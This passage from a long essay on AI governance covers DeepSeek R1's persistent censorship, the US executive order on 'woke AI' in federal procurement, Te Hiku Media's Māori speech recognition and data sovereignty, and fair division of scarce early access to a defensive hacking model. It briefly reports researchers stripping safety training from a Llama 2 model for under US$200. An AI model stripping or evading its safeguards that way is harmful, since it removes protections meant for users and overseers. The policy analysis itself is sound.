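Whether users outside China encounter these restrictions depends on how the developer applied them. Restrictions that the model learnt in training remain in any copy that someone downloads and runs elsewhere, while a filter on the company's own servers has no effect on that copy.

*R1dacted* (2025) found that DeepSeek's R1 was still censored when run on local computers. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the censorship also persisted across languages and passed to smaller models that learnt from R1. But when *R1dacted* tested Alibaba's QwQ-32B on the same 10,030 sensitive prompts, the model clearly refused only 13, though a low refusal count doesn't rule out slanted answers. So the censorship persists abroad in some models, and a buyer has to test each one.

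China's measures cover only services to the mainland public, so they don't require any of this abroad. But training one model for everybody is cheaper than training two, so a Kenyan company that builds a school assistant on R1 could unknowingly pass Chinese restrictions on to pupils.

Censorship can also affect models whose makers were never subject to it. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English. This is probably because state media supply much of the Chinese text these models learn from, and censors have removed much of what would contradict it.

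### The US order on federal purchases

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), on 23 July 2025. It tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means answering factual questions truthfully and admitting uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means not manipulating answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

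The order was partly a response to real failures, such as one company's image generator changing the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders because its makers had put diversity ahead of accuracy. The order also counts building some contested ideas into models, including "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism", as part of DEI.

The White House budget office issued follow-up guidance on 11 December 2025. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to change their buying rules. A seller must supply documents such as its acceptable use policy and a summary of how it trained and tested the model, and must give users a way to report biased answers. An agency can ask for more, including bias test results and a list of changes the developer made to satisfy foreign governments. If a seller refuses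 to fix a violation, the agency can end the contract, and under the order the seller then pays for removing the model.

The guidance sets no pass mark and no list of questions that a model must refuse. It exempts national security systems and expires after two years unless the budget office extends it. In May, the Department of Energy (2026) issued a letter applying the guidance to its own purchases.

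The General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's buying, has been writing a standard contract clause for AI systems. The March 2026 draft named DEI as a dogma that these systems must not favour and let the government suspend a system until the seller resolved any problem, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild (2026). A June revision requires contractors to ensure a model is "developed and monitored" under the two principles, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The agency took comments on the revision until 3 August.

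The Chinese and American rules differ most in whom they bind. China's rules bar any company, Chinese or foreign, from offering the public there a chatbot that rejects socialist values. The American order puts only a company's federal business at risk, so the company can still sell the public a chatbot with any politics it likes. The order says the government should be "hesitant to regulate" how private models work.

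The order could still affect the public, because a developer that wants federal contracts might change the model everybody uses rather than maintain a separate one for the government. The order makes this less likely by letting sellers meet the neutrality principle through disclosure, for instance by showing the government the standing instructions they give the model.

### The authority to speak for a people

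At the signing, Trump said the American people did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models, "and neither do other countries" (Axios, *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars*, 2025). China's government makes a similar claim when it presents one list of values as the nation's. Both claims depend on some authority to say what a whole people believes.

Winning an election gives a government part of the legitimacy it needs to decide what values a model may express. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) argues that voting can give principles for AI a legitimacy that good arguments alone can't, because people have actually endorsed them. But a presidential election is a poor way to endorse such specific principles. Trump won just under half of the popular vote in 2024, and people voted for him for many reasons. His victory entitled him to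 run the government, which includes choosing its software, but it is weak evidence of what Americans want a chatbot to tell them about race.

China's leaders face no competitive national election, though they can point to surveys in which most Chinese people say they support the government. That support may well be genuine, but the surveys are hard to interpret because people can't easily read the case against the government and may worry about who will see their answers. The measures add to that problem by limiting what people can learn from a chatbot.

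The refusals of pro-government petitions also count against the idea that the measures express popular values. If the aim were to reflect what most people believe, there would be little reason to stop the government's supporters from organising. Liu and colleagues suggest that developers may be restricting more than the state wants because mistakes have serious consequences for them. Either way, the rule protects the state from crowds, whatever their views.

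Even an elected government needs limits on what it may impose, and those limits are worth much more if somebody outside the government can enforce them. American courts generally stop the government from telling private publishers which opinions to print, and they would almost certainly strike down a rule like China's. China's constitution also includes a right to free speech, but no Chinese court can strike down a regulation for violating it. Government purchasing needs enforceable limits too, since an administration could use contracts to punish companies whose views it dislikes. One of the two courts in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon found retaliation of this kind.

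It also matters whether people can use other models. Americans can, except when a decision about them depends on an agency's own model. OpenAI's voluntary localisation leaves the same gap. China began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023, before the measures existed. By blocking other models, a government decides what most people will hear instead of just adding its own view to the debate.

Fair treatment of people who disagree is the hardest condition to meet. China's standard protects a Muslim from answers that insult her religion, but not her freedom to criticise the state's policy towards Muslims. The American order has a milder version of the same fault, because it lists the idea of systemic racism as part of a dogma and gives opposing ideas no such label. A civil servant who thinks systemic racism is real can still ask the model to argue her side, because the order allows judgements that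 users request. Vought's guidance restated the principle without the words "such as DEI", which made the rule more even-handed, but the March draft of the contract clause put DEI back.

A neutral rule would be easier to trust if it gave examples of bias in both directions, though a defender could fairly say that any rule against bias starts from the cases that prompted it. Gabriel discusses Rawls's test of what principles people would choose if they didn't know their own beliefs or place in society. Someone who might turn out to be the petitioner would be unlikely to accept a rule under which the model refuses to help her, but she might well accept one that kept the tax office's assistant out of politics.

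### National principles and human rights

Gabriel starts from the danger that some people will use AI to impose their values on everyone else. He argues that even if somebody discovered the true morality, they couldn't persuade everybody by evidence and reason, so building it into a powerful technology could become a form of domination. One alternative is to align a model with the principles of justice of the society that uses it. Gabriel draws on Rawls's idea of an "overlapping consensus", in which people accept the same principles for different religious or philosophical reasons. Non-liberal societies can have such a consensus too.

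This is a serious defence of national values in AI, and it explains why consent matters so much. But Gabriel thinks it succeeds only "up to a point". Some practices are oppressive even when most of a society supports them, and he denies that governing a territory gives someone the right to decide how AI is used there.

He also worries that decent societies with different moral views will come into conflict, as well-meaning groups often do. This is less convincing as an objection to national chatbots, since countries already have different newspapers and school systems and mostly live in peace. The worry would matter more if AI systems acting for different countries had to negotiate with each other or share control of something dangerous.

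Gabriel doubts that anyone can neatly divide advanced AI by country. He compares it to the internet, whose original design still shapes how people use it despite governments' efforts to localise it. Companies have since shown that they can vary a model's language and tone by country fairly easily. The values a model learns in training are harder to contain. R1, for example, kept its restrictions outside China. When that happens, a rule affects people abroad whose own society never endorsed it.

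Gabriel therefore looks for principles that people everywhere could accept, and thinks human rights are a promising source. Most people agree that everyone deserves some protection from violence, and perhaps also food, shelter, health care and education. He points to support for human rights in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought. A religious believer might accept these rights out of a belief that life is sacred, while an atheist might accept them because they reduce suffering.

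Critics have long argued that human rights favor Western cultures, because they put the individual's claims ahead of duties to family and community. The 1948 vote on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives them some support. No country voted against it, but eight abstained, and most of Africa was under colonial rule and had no vote. Gabriel raises a related concern about codes of AI ethics. A review of 84 of them found that Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia were underrepresented, and that companies and industry had produced the largest share. He concludes that talk of a global consensus on AI may be premature.

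Where an idea comes from doesn't settle whether people can share it. China's government doesn't reject socialism as a foreign imposition, although Marx was German. A better question is whether the people who live under a practice would accept it if they could safely refuse. A country's own dissidents often appeal to human rights when they refuse, though they may be unusual, and foreigners may hear more from them than from other citizens.

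The objection is stronger against a long list of rights than a short one. The United States has ratified the main treaty on civil and political rights but not the one on economic and social rights, and China has done the reverse. Both have ratified the treaties against torture and racial discrimination. A model that followed only what both countries have accepted in these treaties would have clear instructions about torture but none about petitions or health care.

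Gabriel adds that human rights mainly govern how states treat individuals, so it isn't obvious what they require of an AI system. A right to peaceful assembly bars the police from breaking up a lawful meeting, but it doesn't clearly oblige a company's chatbot to write the invitations. If the chatbot refuses because of a government rule, the complaint against it is much stronger, because the state is then using the company to restrict the meeting.

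## Māori speech technology and the claims of communities without a state

Some peoples, such as the Māori, the Indigenous people of New Zealand, have no government of their own to order a national model or ask Washington for access. Nearly a million New Zealanders have Māori ancestors. They vote in the country's elections, but their tribes, or iwi, can't pass laws or raise taxes. Even so, a small radio station built speech technology for their language, te reo Māori, and then refused to give away the recordings used to build it.

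### How a radio station taught a computer te reo

Te Hiku Media broadcasts from Kaitaia, a poor town in the far north, and belongs to five local iwi. It has recorded native speakers of te reo Māori since 1990. It wanted to put transcripts beside the recordings so that learners could look up words, but few people knew the language well enough to type out thousands of hours of speech. A speech recogniser could do the typing, but training one requires audio that people have already transcribed.

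Pulitzer Center's *A New Vision of Artificial Intelligence for the People* (2022) describes how Te Hiku got round this. Many people who couldn't have transcribed an elder's speech could read a sentence aloud. Te Hiku gave them sentences that covered all the sounds of the language and offered $5,000 to the community group that recorded the most. It approached canoe-racing teams and dance troupes, among other groups. In ten days, about 2,500 people made some 200,000 recordings totalling 310 hours. Te Hiku used the recordings to adapt an open-source model from Mozilla, and its first speech recogniser was 86 per cent accurate.

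*Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) reports that the training data for later versions grew from about 400 hours of speech to 5,000, while the word error rate fell from 27 to 10 per cent. This rate is the number of words a model gets wrong, leaves out or adds, as a share of the words spoken.

Te Hiku held back one new version of its model even though the error rate had improved. Native speakers in the far north often pronounce "wh" as "h", so *whakarongo* ("listen") sounds like *hakarongo*. Earlier models had spelt such words correctly, but this one turned *whakamua* ("forward") into *haka mua*, which is gibberish. The team suspected that 930 hours of added English recordings had taught the model to write an "h" sound as "h". They fixed the problem by adding about 90 hours of speech with more regional variety and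 over 500 hours of synthetic recordings that switch between languages. A developer who looked only at the average error rate might have released the faulty model, because a mistake confined to one region hardly changes that average.

### The commercial systems

An IEEE Spectrum article republished by Telkom University (2026) puts Te Hiku's accuracy at 92 per cent for te reo and 82 per cent for bilingual speech. According to Scoop (2024), Peter-Lucas Jones, who runs Te Hiku, said big technology companies still lagged in te reo pronunciation. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and Te Hiku designed the test it uses to measure its error rate. It is uncertain whether Te Hiku is ahead of the latest commercial systems and, if so, by how much.

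Technology companies have become better at handling te reo Māori. In 2017 a campaign by Google, Vodafone and the Māori Language Commission collected more than 67,000 place names for a pronunciation app. Google then told its partners that its voice platform couldn't recognise te reo, according to Waatea News' *Māori beat Google at machine learning* (2022). In 2026 Google Maps introduced an AI voice meant to pronounce New Zealand's town names properly, though not yet its street names. ChatGPT and Claude now write fluent standard te reo.

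Companies trained commercial AI models in te reo Māori partly on text that Māori communities and academics had written, without asking them. Chandran (2023) reported in *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages* that OpenAI trained Whisper, its free speech-recognition model, on 1,381 hours of te reo found on the web. Te Hiku's refusal to share therefore kept its own recordings out of commercial AI, but not the language, and left Te Hiku with recordings it could use in bargaining.

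### Guardianship instead of open release

In 2018 Lionbridge, an American translation company, offered to pay te reo speakers to help develop speech recognition. 1News' *Free te reo language software developer upset about multinational’s forays* (2018) reported Te Hiku's objection that such companies would sell the language back to the people it came from. Lionbridge replied that technology often left out minority languages and that its work was important for te reo's future.

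Te Hiku Media won't put its recordings on the web for anyone to use. Its paper *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* (2022) argues that open data mostly helps people with the resources to exploit it, and that colonisation left Māori with few such resources. If the recordings were open, anyone could download them, but Google would get far more out of them than a school in Kaitaia.

Te Hiku wrote a licence based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship. Te Hiku looks after the recordings without claiming to own them, and contributors keep their rights. It decides requests to use the data according to Māori custom, and any benefit must go back to the people the data came from. The licence also forbids using the tools for discrimination or surveillance, according to The Spinoff. Te Hiku Media's *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License*, a version for its online tools, lets whoever submits data remain its guardian,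 so a tribe can have its recordings transcribed without giving them up.

The licence is an example of Indigenous data sovereignty, the idea that a people should govern the data that comes from it or describes it. The best-known statement of the idea is the CARE principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019. CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. The data should benefit the people it comes from, and they should decide who uses it. Users must be able to show how they are supporting that people, and must put its rights and wellbeing first throughout. Many scientists follow the FAIR rules, under which data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. The alliance wrote CARE to complement these rules, which don't cover who gains from the reuse.

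Enforcing any of this is difficult, because a licence binds only those who accept it. *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (Willison, 2023) quotes a post in which Te Hiku's team asked who had given Whisper's makers the right to build on Indigenous data. Article 31 of the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples supports the complaint by recognising a right to control traditional knowledge and oral traditions. But the declaration isn't binding, and New Zealand voted against it in 2007 before endorsing it in 2010.

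### Catalan, with a government behind it

Catalonia has a parliament, a public broadcaster and schools that teach in Catalan, though it isn't a state. Its government backs Aina, a language-technology project at the public Barcelona Supercomputing Center. Aina has released Matxa, a synthetic voice that speaks several Catalan dialects. The centre has also trained language models, called Salamandra, on text in 35 European languages, including Catalan.

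The Catalan government encouraged people to record sentences for Common Voice, Mozilla's public collection of speech. Anyone could download those recordings for any purpose, which Te Hiku won't allow with its own. Sharing was less risky for Catalans because their government could pay for a Catalan system whether or not Google built one, so they didn't have to depend on Google.

Te Hiku has also had public money, but it had to compete for grants. According to RNZ, New Zealand's public broadcaster, its main grant runs for seven years from 2020, and Te Hiku was the only applicant from outside the universities to win that kind of funding. Public power gave Catalan a more dependable source of money, a supercomputer, and an elected body that could decide to publish. That doesn't explain the whole difference, because Catalan also has about ten million speakers and far more text. Public power also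 didn't settle who decides for the language, since Valencians have their own regional government and many of them deny that what they speak is Catalan.

### Which claims depend on history

People read sentences into their phones after Te Hiku promised to look after the audio and let them keep ownership. Speakers of any language could hold a developer to the same promise, so the claim to control recordings does not depend on a history of suppression. Each person gave about seven and a half minutes on average, too little to train anything by itself, so the value lies in the collection. The 2,500 contributors are in much the same position as Anna and Beta, who together had a claim to the value of their joint project that neither could make alone. The contributors can have such a claim even if the Māori people as a whole own nothing.

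An elder who recites a genealogy reveals facts about relatives who never agreed to it, which is a good reason to ask the family as well as the elder. That reason hardly applies to a teenager reading out a sentence about the weather, and it doesn't give anyone control of the language itself. If Google hires a different speaker to read the same sentence, she doesn't clearly wrong anyone by accepting.

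Redress, by contrast, depends on what happened to te reo. The Native Schools Act of 1867 required schools to teach Māori children only in English, and some schools beat pupils for speaking their own language. Urbanisation later broke up many Māori communities. Within a generation, the share of Māori who spoke te reo fell from 90 per cent to 12 per cent. A woman whose grandmother was beaten for speaking it may now be paying for evening classes in a language she would otherwise have learnt at home. Redress can therefore be owed to living individuals, even though most of the pupils who were beaten are dead.

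Māori also have a claim as a group, based on a promise the British Crown made in the Treaty of Waitangi, which it signed with Māori chiefs in 1840. In 1986 a tribunal found that te reo, the Māori language, was among the treasures the treaty protects. Parliament made te reo an official language the next year.

New Zealand owes Māori a debt for suppressing their language, but a company doesn't take on that debt by entering the market. Jones complained to the Pulitzer Center that the people who had beaten the language out of Māori would now sell it back to them. One of the companies he had in mind was Duolingo, an American maker of language-learning apps that had no role in running New Zealand's schools. The history still gives such a company a reason to ask permission and pay properly for te reo recordings. They are scarce largely because of the suppression, and a company that takes them without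 paying knowingly profits from that harm.

New Zealand's Cantonese speakers have a similar grievance but no treaty to cite. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Multilingual Oral History Research* (Wong, Wong She and colleagues, 2026) describes a poll tax on Chinese immigrants from 1881 and a ban on language teachers entering the country. A survey of Wellington families in the 1990s found that 71 per cent of people had stopped speaking Cantonese over three generations. Wong and colleagues used Whisper to transcribe nearly 13 hours of interviews with elders. This took five hours, while typing them out might have taken about 500, but one version of the model transcribed "thank you" in Taishanese, a related variety, as "or Dear". These families also have a claim against New Zealand. It may be less urgent than the Māori claim, because Cantonese will survive in Hong Kong whatever happens in Wellington,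 whereas te reo has no other homeland.

Any small language community can argue that it should have a working tool. Makah, a language of the Pacific Northwest coast, has only about a dozen speakers, and two Indigenous technologists are trying to build speech recognition for it. Their case rests on need, which would be just as great if the language had declined without anyone suppressing it. As with Burmese, though, a commercial model may meet that need, and a learner in Auckland who wants to practise te reo with ChatGPT may not mind who owns the model.

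Giving Māori control over their data can therefore conflict with providing speech tools in their language. In *Māori language governance & removal*, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, mmitchell proposed consulting Māori about how their data could be used and retraining Whisper without te reo. That would respect people who object to what OpenAI took, but it would deprive learners who never objected of a free tool. Copies already downloaded would still work. Consulting first and removing only disputed recordings would be fairer to both groups, if OpenAI can still tell which recordings it used.

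### Who may speak for te reo

Te Hiku has a limited mandate. In 2013 elders and other native speakers met at a local *marae*, a communal meeting place, and passed the resolutions that led Te Hiku into digital work. The local tribes also gave Jones permission to digitise the archive. But this consent came from five tribes in one region, and 84 per cent of their members live outside it.

In *Can te reo Māori be digitally colonised?*, the Māori writer Karaitiana Taiuru praised Te Hiku's work but criticised its campaign against Lionbridge, pointing out that Te Hiku had a conflict of interest because it was competing with Lionbridge to digitise te reo. Taiuru also argued that no person or tribe owns te reo, nor do Māori as a whole, because it is an official language that campaigners fought to have everybody use. Taiuru's *Māori Data Sovereignty Licences* (2021) proposed five alternatives based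 on Te Hiku's licence, so the two sides agree that Māori data needs protection but differ over who may claim to be protecting it.

Te Taka Keegan, a computer scientist at the University of Waikato, would give the authority to individual tribes. He and a student built a synthetic voice in the Waikato-Maniapoto dialect from less than eight hours of recordings by one woman, Ngaringi Katipa. Keegan says the voice belongs to her under ordinary intellectual property rules but to the collective from a Māori perspective, and he wants her three tribes to be its guardians. The difference could matter if Katipa and the tribes disagreed about how to use the voice.

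Existing representative bodies have mostly responded by making their own agreements. The Māori Language Commission, a state agency, worked with Google on the new Maps voice. In Te Ao Māori News' *Te reo Māori pronunciation to be improved on Google Maps* (2026), the commission's chief executive, Ngahiwi Apanui-Barr, presented the voice as a step towards making te reo an everyday language. The commission is the first guardian of the list of Māori words, and a wider group is planned for later. The commission has a legal duty to promote te reo, and would do that badly if it waited for every tribe to agree. But a minister appoints its board members, so it is an awkward body to press claims against the government.

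Te Hiku expects to deal with large companies eventually, because te reo won't be on every phone without them. Keegan has already accepted money from Google, with no conditions attached. *University of Waikato AI voice project backs Māori-led ‘sovereign AI’* (Te Ao Māori News, 2026) reports that he suspected that the email offering the money was a hoax.

How much authority a spokesperson needs depends on the claim. Te Hiku can speak for people who trusted it with their recordings, but not for a broadcaster in Wellington whose archive was used to train Whisper. A settlement with the Crown needs a body that many more Māori have accepted as their representative. Nobody needs a mandate to ask Google to fix its pronunciation of a town's name, and the commission lets anybody report a mispronunciation on its website.

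### When no government makes the claim

Claims for redress will often belong to peoples without a state, because it was usually a state that suppressed their language. Yet most arrangements for sharing or adapting frontier models are made with governments. Estonia, with about 1.4 million people, got its own version of ChatGPT partly because it had a ministry to negotiate one. Māori would have to rely on New Zealand's government, which owes them redress and may not want to draw attention to that obligation. Kurdish speakers in Turkey might do worse, because their government restricted the use of Kurdish for decades, and a model tuned to its idea of the nation could serve them less well than an ordinary foreign one.

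Developers could instead negotiate directly with communities. That is feasible for Māori, who have tribal organisations, radio stations and their own data scientists. Jason Edward Lewis, who co-organises a network on Indigenous AI, told the Pulitzer Center that most other communities are too small to have Te Hiku's luck. Choosing a negotiating partner would also give a company power over the community's politics, since the company could pick whichever body asked for least.

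Rules would reach more people if they did not depend on an organisation negotiating for a language's speakers. A developer could publish its error rates for each language and major dialect, accept corrections from any speaker, and remove a recording when the person who made it objects. These measures would not reduce New Zealand's obligations to Māori, which only New Zealand can meet.

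## How scarce access would be divided by state, by person and by need

Publishing a model's error rate for te reo Māori doesn't deprive Burmese speakers of anything. Early access to a model that finds software flaws is harder to share, because computing capacity is limited and each extra user before release adds some risk. Some will have to wait, and who should wait depends on which standard of fairness is used.

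Suppose a developer has 100 units of early defensive access to divide among three states. Alta has 10 million people, Bena 40 million and Cora 50 million. With the new model's help, criminals could break into the software of 100 hospitals in Alta, 600 in Bena and 300 in Cora. Each unit is enough to repair five of these exposed hospitals before the public release, so at most half of the 1,000 can be repaired in time. The table shows each state's units and, in brackets, the share of its exposed hospitals it could repair by then.

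| Rule | Alta | Bena | Cora |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares per state | 33.3 (100%) | 33.3 (28%) | 33.3 (56%) |
| By population | 10 (50%) | 40 (33%) | 50 (83%) |
| By exposed hospitals | 10 (50%) | 60 (50%) | 30 (50%) |
| 15 each, the rest by exposed hospitals | 20.5 (100%) | 48 (40%) | 31.5 (53%) |

Equal shares per state treat states as the United Nations General Assembly does, where each member has one vote. A resident of Alta gets five times as much as a resident of Cora, and Alta has 13 units that its hospitals can't use. None of the standards that count persons supports this division. A defender would have to say that Alta, as a state, is owed as much as Cora.

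Dividing access by population gives each person an equal share, at one unit per million people. That is fair if people have a claim to the access itself. If their claim is to a safe hospital, the rule benefits Cora much more than Bena for no good reason.

Dividing by exposed hospitals fits Broome's rule of satisfying claims in proportion to their strength, if the hospitals' claims are equally strong. Half a repair is of little use, so each hospital would instead get a 50 per cent chance of a full repair through a lottery. Counting patients would be better than counting hospitals, since one hospital may serve ten times as many people as another. Someone who gives priority to the worst off might want Bena to have more than 60 units if its patients are the poorest.

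The floor of 15 applies the sufficientarian idea of guaranteeing enough to states rather than to people. A resident of Alta still gets more than three times as much as a resident of Cora. The floor is easier to defend if access is useless below some minimum. For example, Alta may have a patient-records system that no other country uses, and searching it may take 15 units regardless of its population. Without a fixed requirement like that, the floor is just a weaker version of equal shares per state.

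### When a state is only a channel

Redrawing a border is one way to tell whether a rule serves states or their residents. Suppose Cora splits into five states of 10 million people each. There are now seven states, so equal shares would raise the former Corans' total from 33 units to 71, although their hospitals are no more exposed than before. Under the fourth rule, the seven floors would require 105 units, more than the developer has. If access is divided by population or by exposed hospitals, the former Corans' combined share stays the same.

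A state claims access only on its residents' behalf when its share depends on facts about them and it has to pass the benefit on to them. If it keeps the benefit, the supplier may look for another way to reach them.

Even when states are meant only to pass access on to people, dividing the supply among states before considering who needs it most can go wrong. In *Ethical allocation of scarce vaccine doses*, Alós-Ferrer, García-Segarra and Ginés-Vilar (2022) proved that only one rule serves the most urgent group everywhere first and gives people in the same group the same chance wherever they live. That rule first divides the supply among the groups, then divides each group's portion among the territories in proportion to how many of its members live in each.

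Suppose 400 of the exposed hospitals have emergency departments and should come first: 20 in Alta, 300 in Bena and 80 in Cora. If the developer divides the units by population, Bena can repair only 200 of its 300 emergency hospitals, while Alta and Cora can repair all of theirs and 200 less urgent ones. If it divides them by the number of exposed hospitals, every emergency hospital is covered, but Bena has no units left for its other hospitals, while Alta and Cora can each repair about a third of theirs.

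Under the rule that Alós-Ferrer and colleagues identified, the 400 emergency hospitals get the first 80 units: 4 in Alta, 60 in Bena and 16 in Cora. The other 20 units repair a sixth of the remaining hospitals in each state. In total, Alta gets about 7 units, Bena 70 and Cora 23. Bena gets more than under any rule in the table, although nobody intended to favour it. Each state's share is the sum of what its hospitals should get. But the proof assumes an order of urgency, and people may disagree strongly about that order.

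### The dispute over COVID-19 vaccines

Governments and philosophers had a similar argument in 2020 about how to divide COVID-19 vaccines. The World Health Organization (WHO) and two partner organisations were setting up COVAX, a scheme to buy vaccines and share them among countries. The WHO proposed giving each country doses in proportion to its population, starting with enough for 3 per cent of its people and continuing until every country had vaccinated 20 per cent.

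Emanuel, Persad and colleagues argued in *An ethical framework for global vaccine allocation* (2020) that dividing doses among countries by population confused equality with identical treatment. Two countries of the same size could have very different numbers of deaths, and nobody would hand out HIV drugs by population without considering how many people had HIV. Governments would receive the doses first, but Emanuel and colleagues held that a fair division must reflect concern for the people who are eventually vaccinated.

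Their alternative, the Fair Priority Model, has three phases. In the first, doses go where each would prevent the most early death, measured in years of life lost. If a standard table gives a 30-year-old 60 more years and an 80-year-old 10, preventing the younger person's death counts six times as much. The table is the same for every country, so a life saved at 30 counts equally in Malawi and Japan even though Malawians die younger on average. The second phase adds poverty and lost national income as criteria, and the third favours countries where the virus is spreading fastest.

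Critics objected to the model on several grounds. *Combatting Covid-19* called it unethically selective and complained that it contained very little about dividing vaccines between countries. The complaint about countries is overstated, since the model ranks them in every phase. The charge of selectivity is harder to dismiss, because an 80-year-old could fairly object to her death counting for a sixth as much as someone else's.

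In *Just allocation of COVID-19 vaccines* (2021), Herlitz, Lederman and colleagues argued that both COVAX and the Fair Priority Model still paid too much attention to countries, when fairness is mainly about the claims of individuals, most of whom had little choice about where they live. They objected to giving people lower priority because their country lacked freezers or roads. Emanuel and colleagues had accepted that a country might have to show it could administer its doses, since wasted doses save nobody, but added that fairness might also require helping poor countries build that capacity. Both groups would help a country without freezers to get them, but they disagree about what it is owed in the meantime.

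Specialists interviewed for *Expert Views on COVAX and Equitable Global Access to COVID-19 Vaccines* thought the population rule had helped persuade countries to join COVAX, including some that paid for their own doses. A fairer formula might have left poor countries worse off if rich ones had refused to take part.

The European Union also divided its jointly purchased Covid-19 vaccines by population. By late spring 2021, according to Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, Spain and Belgium had fully vaccinated enough people to cover their health workers and everyone over 70, and could have moved on to people in their sixties. France and Denmark had not reached that point. Some of the difference may come from national choices, such as how long to wait between doses, rather than from the population formula.

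### What was delivered

The population rule at first ignored the doses countries had bought themselves. In late June 2021 COVAX sent about 530,000 doses to Britain, more than double what it sent to all of Africa that month, according to WHYY's *Rich nations dip into COVAX supply while poor wait for shots*. COVAX changed the rule for October's supply to send doses only to the countries with the lowest coverage, Malay Mail (2021) reported.

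By 8 December 2021, a year after the first vaccination outside a trial, 68.8 per cent of people in high-income countries were fully vaccinated against COVID-19, compared with 3.57 per cent in low-income ones. *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022) estimated that vaccines would have prevented 45 per cent more deaths in low-income countries if each had reached COVAX's target of 20 per cent coverage. The gap had narrowed considerably by the time COVAX closed at the end of 2023, after delivering nearly 2 billion doses. Two-dose coverage had reached 57 per cent in its lower-income members, against 67 per cent worldwide, according to UNICEF's *COVID-19 vaccinations shift to regular immunisation as COVAX draws to a close* (2023).

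*Estimating the impact of COVID-19 vaccine inequities* modelled 20 poorer countries and found that delivering the same number of doses as early as rich countries got theirs could have prevented between 6 and 50 per cent of COVID-19 deaths, depending on the country. Access to a frontier model for defensive purposes is also most valuable early.

A better formula would not have fixed most of this shortfall, because a formula applies only to the supply that reaches the common pool. Watson and colleagues attribute the shortfall mainly to COVAX's lack of supply, as some countries bought up much of the world's vaccine and manufacturers failed to meet their contracts with the scheme.

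The same could happen with early access. Suppose Cora signs a private contract for 60 of the 100 units before anyone else hears about them. If the developer divides the other 40 by exposed hospitals and ignores the contract, Cora gets another 12, or 72 in all. If the developer instead counts what each state already has, as COVAX did in October 2021, Cora gets no more, Alta gets about 6 and Bena gets about 34. Bena still gets far less than the 60 it would have had without the contract.

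### Where the comparison fails

A developer can copy a model's parameters at almost no cost, but running the model takes computing capacity, which is limited. Emanuel, Buchanan and colleagues (2021), in *What are the obligations of pharmaceutical companies in a global health emergency?*, drew a similar distinction between knowledge of how to make a vaccine, which any number of people can use at once, and the doses, which run out. Sharing the parameters wouldn't help Alta much if it had no chips.

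Software repairs are also easy to copy. If all 1,000 hospitals use the same records system, the best plan might be to give most of the 100 units to whichever team searches best, wherever it is, as long as it reports what it finds. Alta's patients would have no complaint about lacking access if they got the repairs when everyone else did.

Sharing a hacking model widely, unlike sharing a vaccine, can help the criminals it is meant to protect against. Suppose each organisation with early access has an independent 1 per cent chance of losing the model to a thief. With three national agencies, the chance of at least one theft is about 3 per cent. With 100 organisations, it is about 63 per cent. This is a good reason to distribute access through states, even if only their residents' claims count, provided that the agencies guard the model as well as the other organisations would and use it for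 repairs rather than spying.

Measuring need would be harder too. Emanuel and colleagues thought that few governments would exaggerate their outbreaks, because they needed to reassure visitors and investors. But a government would probably report vulnerable hospitals in secret, to avoid telling attackers where to look, so exaggerating would not put off visitors or investors. Since new models come out every few months, a government could also neglect repairs to claim more access with each release.

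This makes one objection to dividing by need more serious. If Cora has fewer exposed hospitals than Bena because it spent years replacing old software, it might complain that the need rule punishes it for being careful. When countries that had controlled the virus made a similar complaint, Emanuel and colleagues replied that individuals often had little say in what their governments did, and that doctors treat smokers for lung cancer. That reply is still a reason to protect Bena's patients the first time, but by the fifth time the developer could reasonably require Bena's government to show that it had started replacing its old software.

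### Access in tiers

Some recent proposals would set rules for who qualifies for a model before its capacity is divided. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) suggests three tiers. Models for learning would have deliberately limited abilities, and anyone could download them anonymously. Models for research and business would require more identification and monitoring as their abilities increased. Only vetted organisations could use frontier models, under contracts that let the provider record their use and end their access.

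The limits on frontier models exist because a developer can't recall or repair a downloaded copy. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model using less than US$200 of computing. A developer therefore can't learn much about what a modified copy will do by testing the original.

Tiers of this kind judge an organisation by its purpose and its security, so a hospital in Lisbon would face the same test as one in Nebraska. This improves on the nationality rule of June 2026. But Toh and Jain would base access on technical safeguards as well as need, and the hospitals with the greatest need often have the weakest safeguards. The American list of trusted partners has the same problem. A national agency could hold the model for such a hospital, but only if the country has a competent agency.

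Toh and Jain want independent bodies to define the tiers. National AI safety institutes would run the system in their own countries, and an international standards body would publish the criteria. Malawi might then depend on another country's institute to certify its hospitals. The tiers don't determine how to divide 100 units among 1,000 hospitals that all qualify.

### A guaranteed minimum of AI agents

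The same questions arise for ordinary use as people hand over more work to AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) separates unequal access to agents into availability, quality and quantity. A person may have no agent, a worse one than her neighbour's, or only one when her neighbour has hundreds. More agents help because they can try many approaches at once, though the benefit shrinks quickly when they are all alike.

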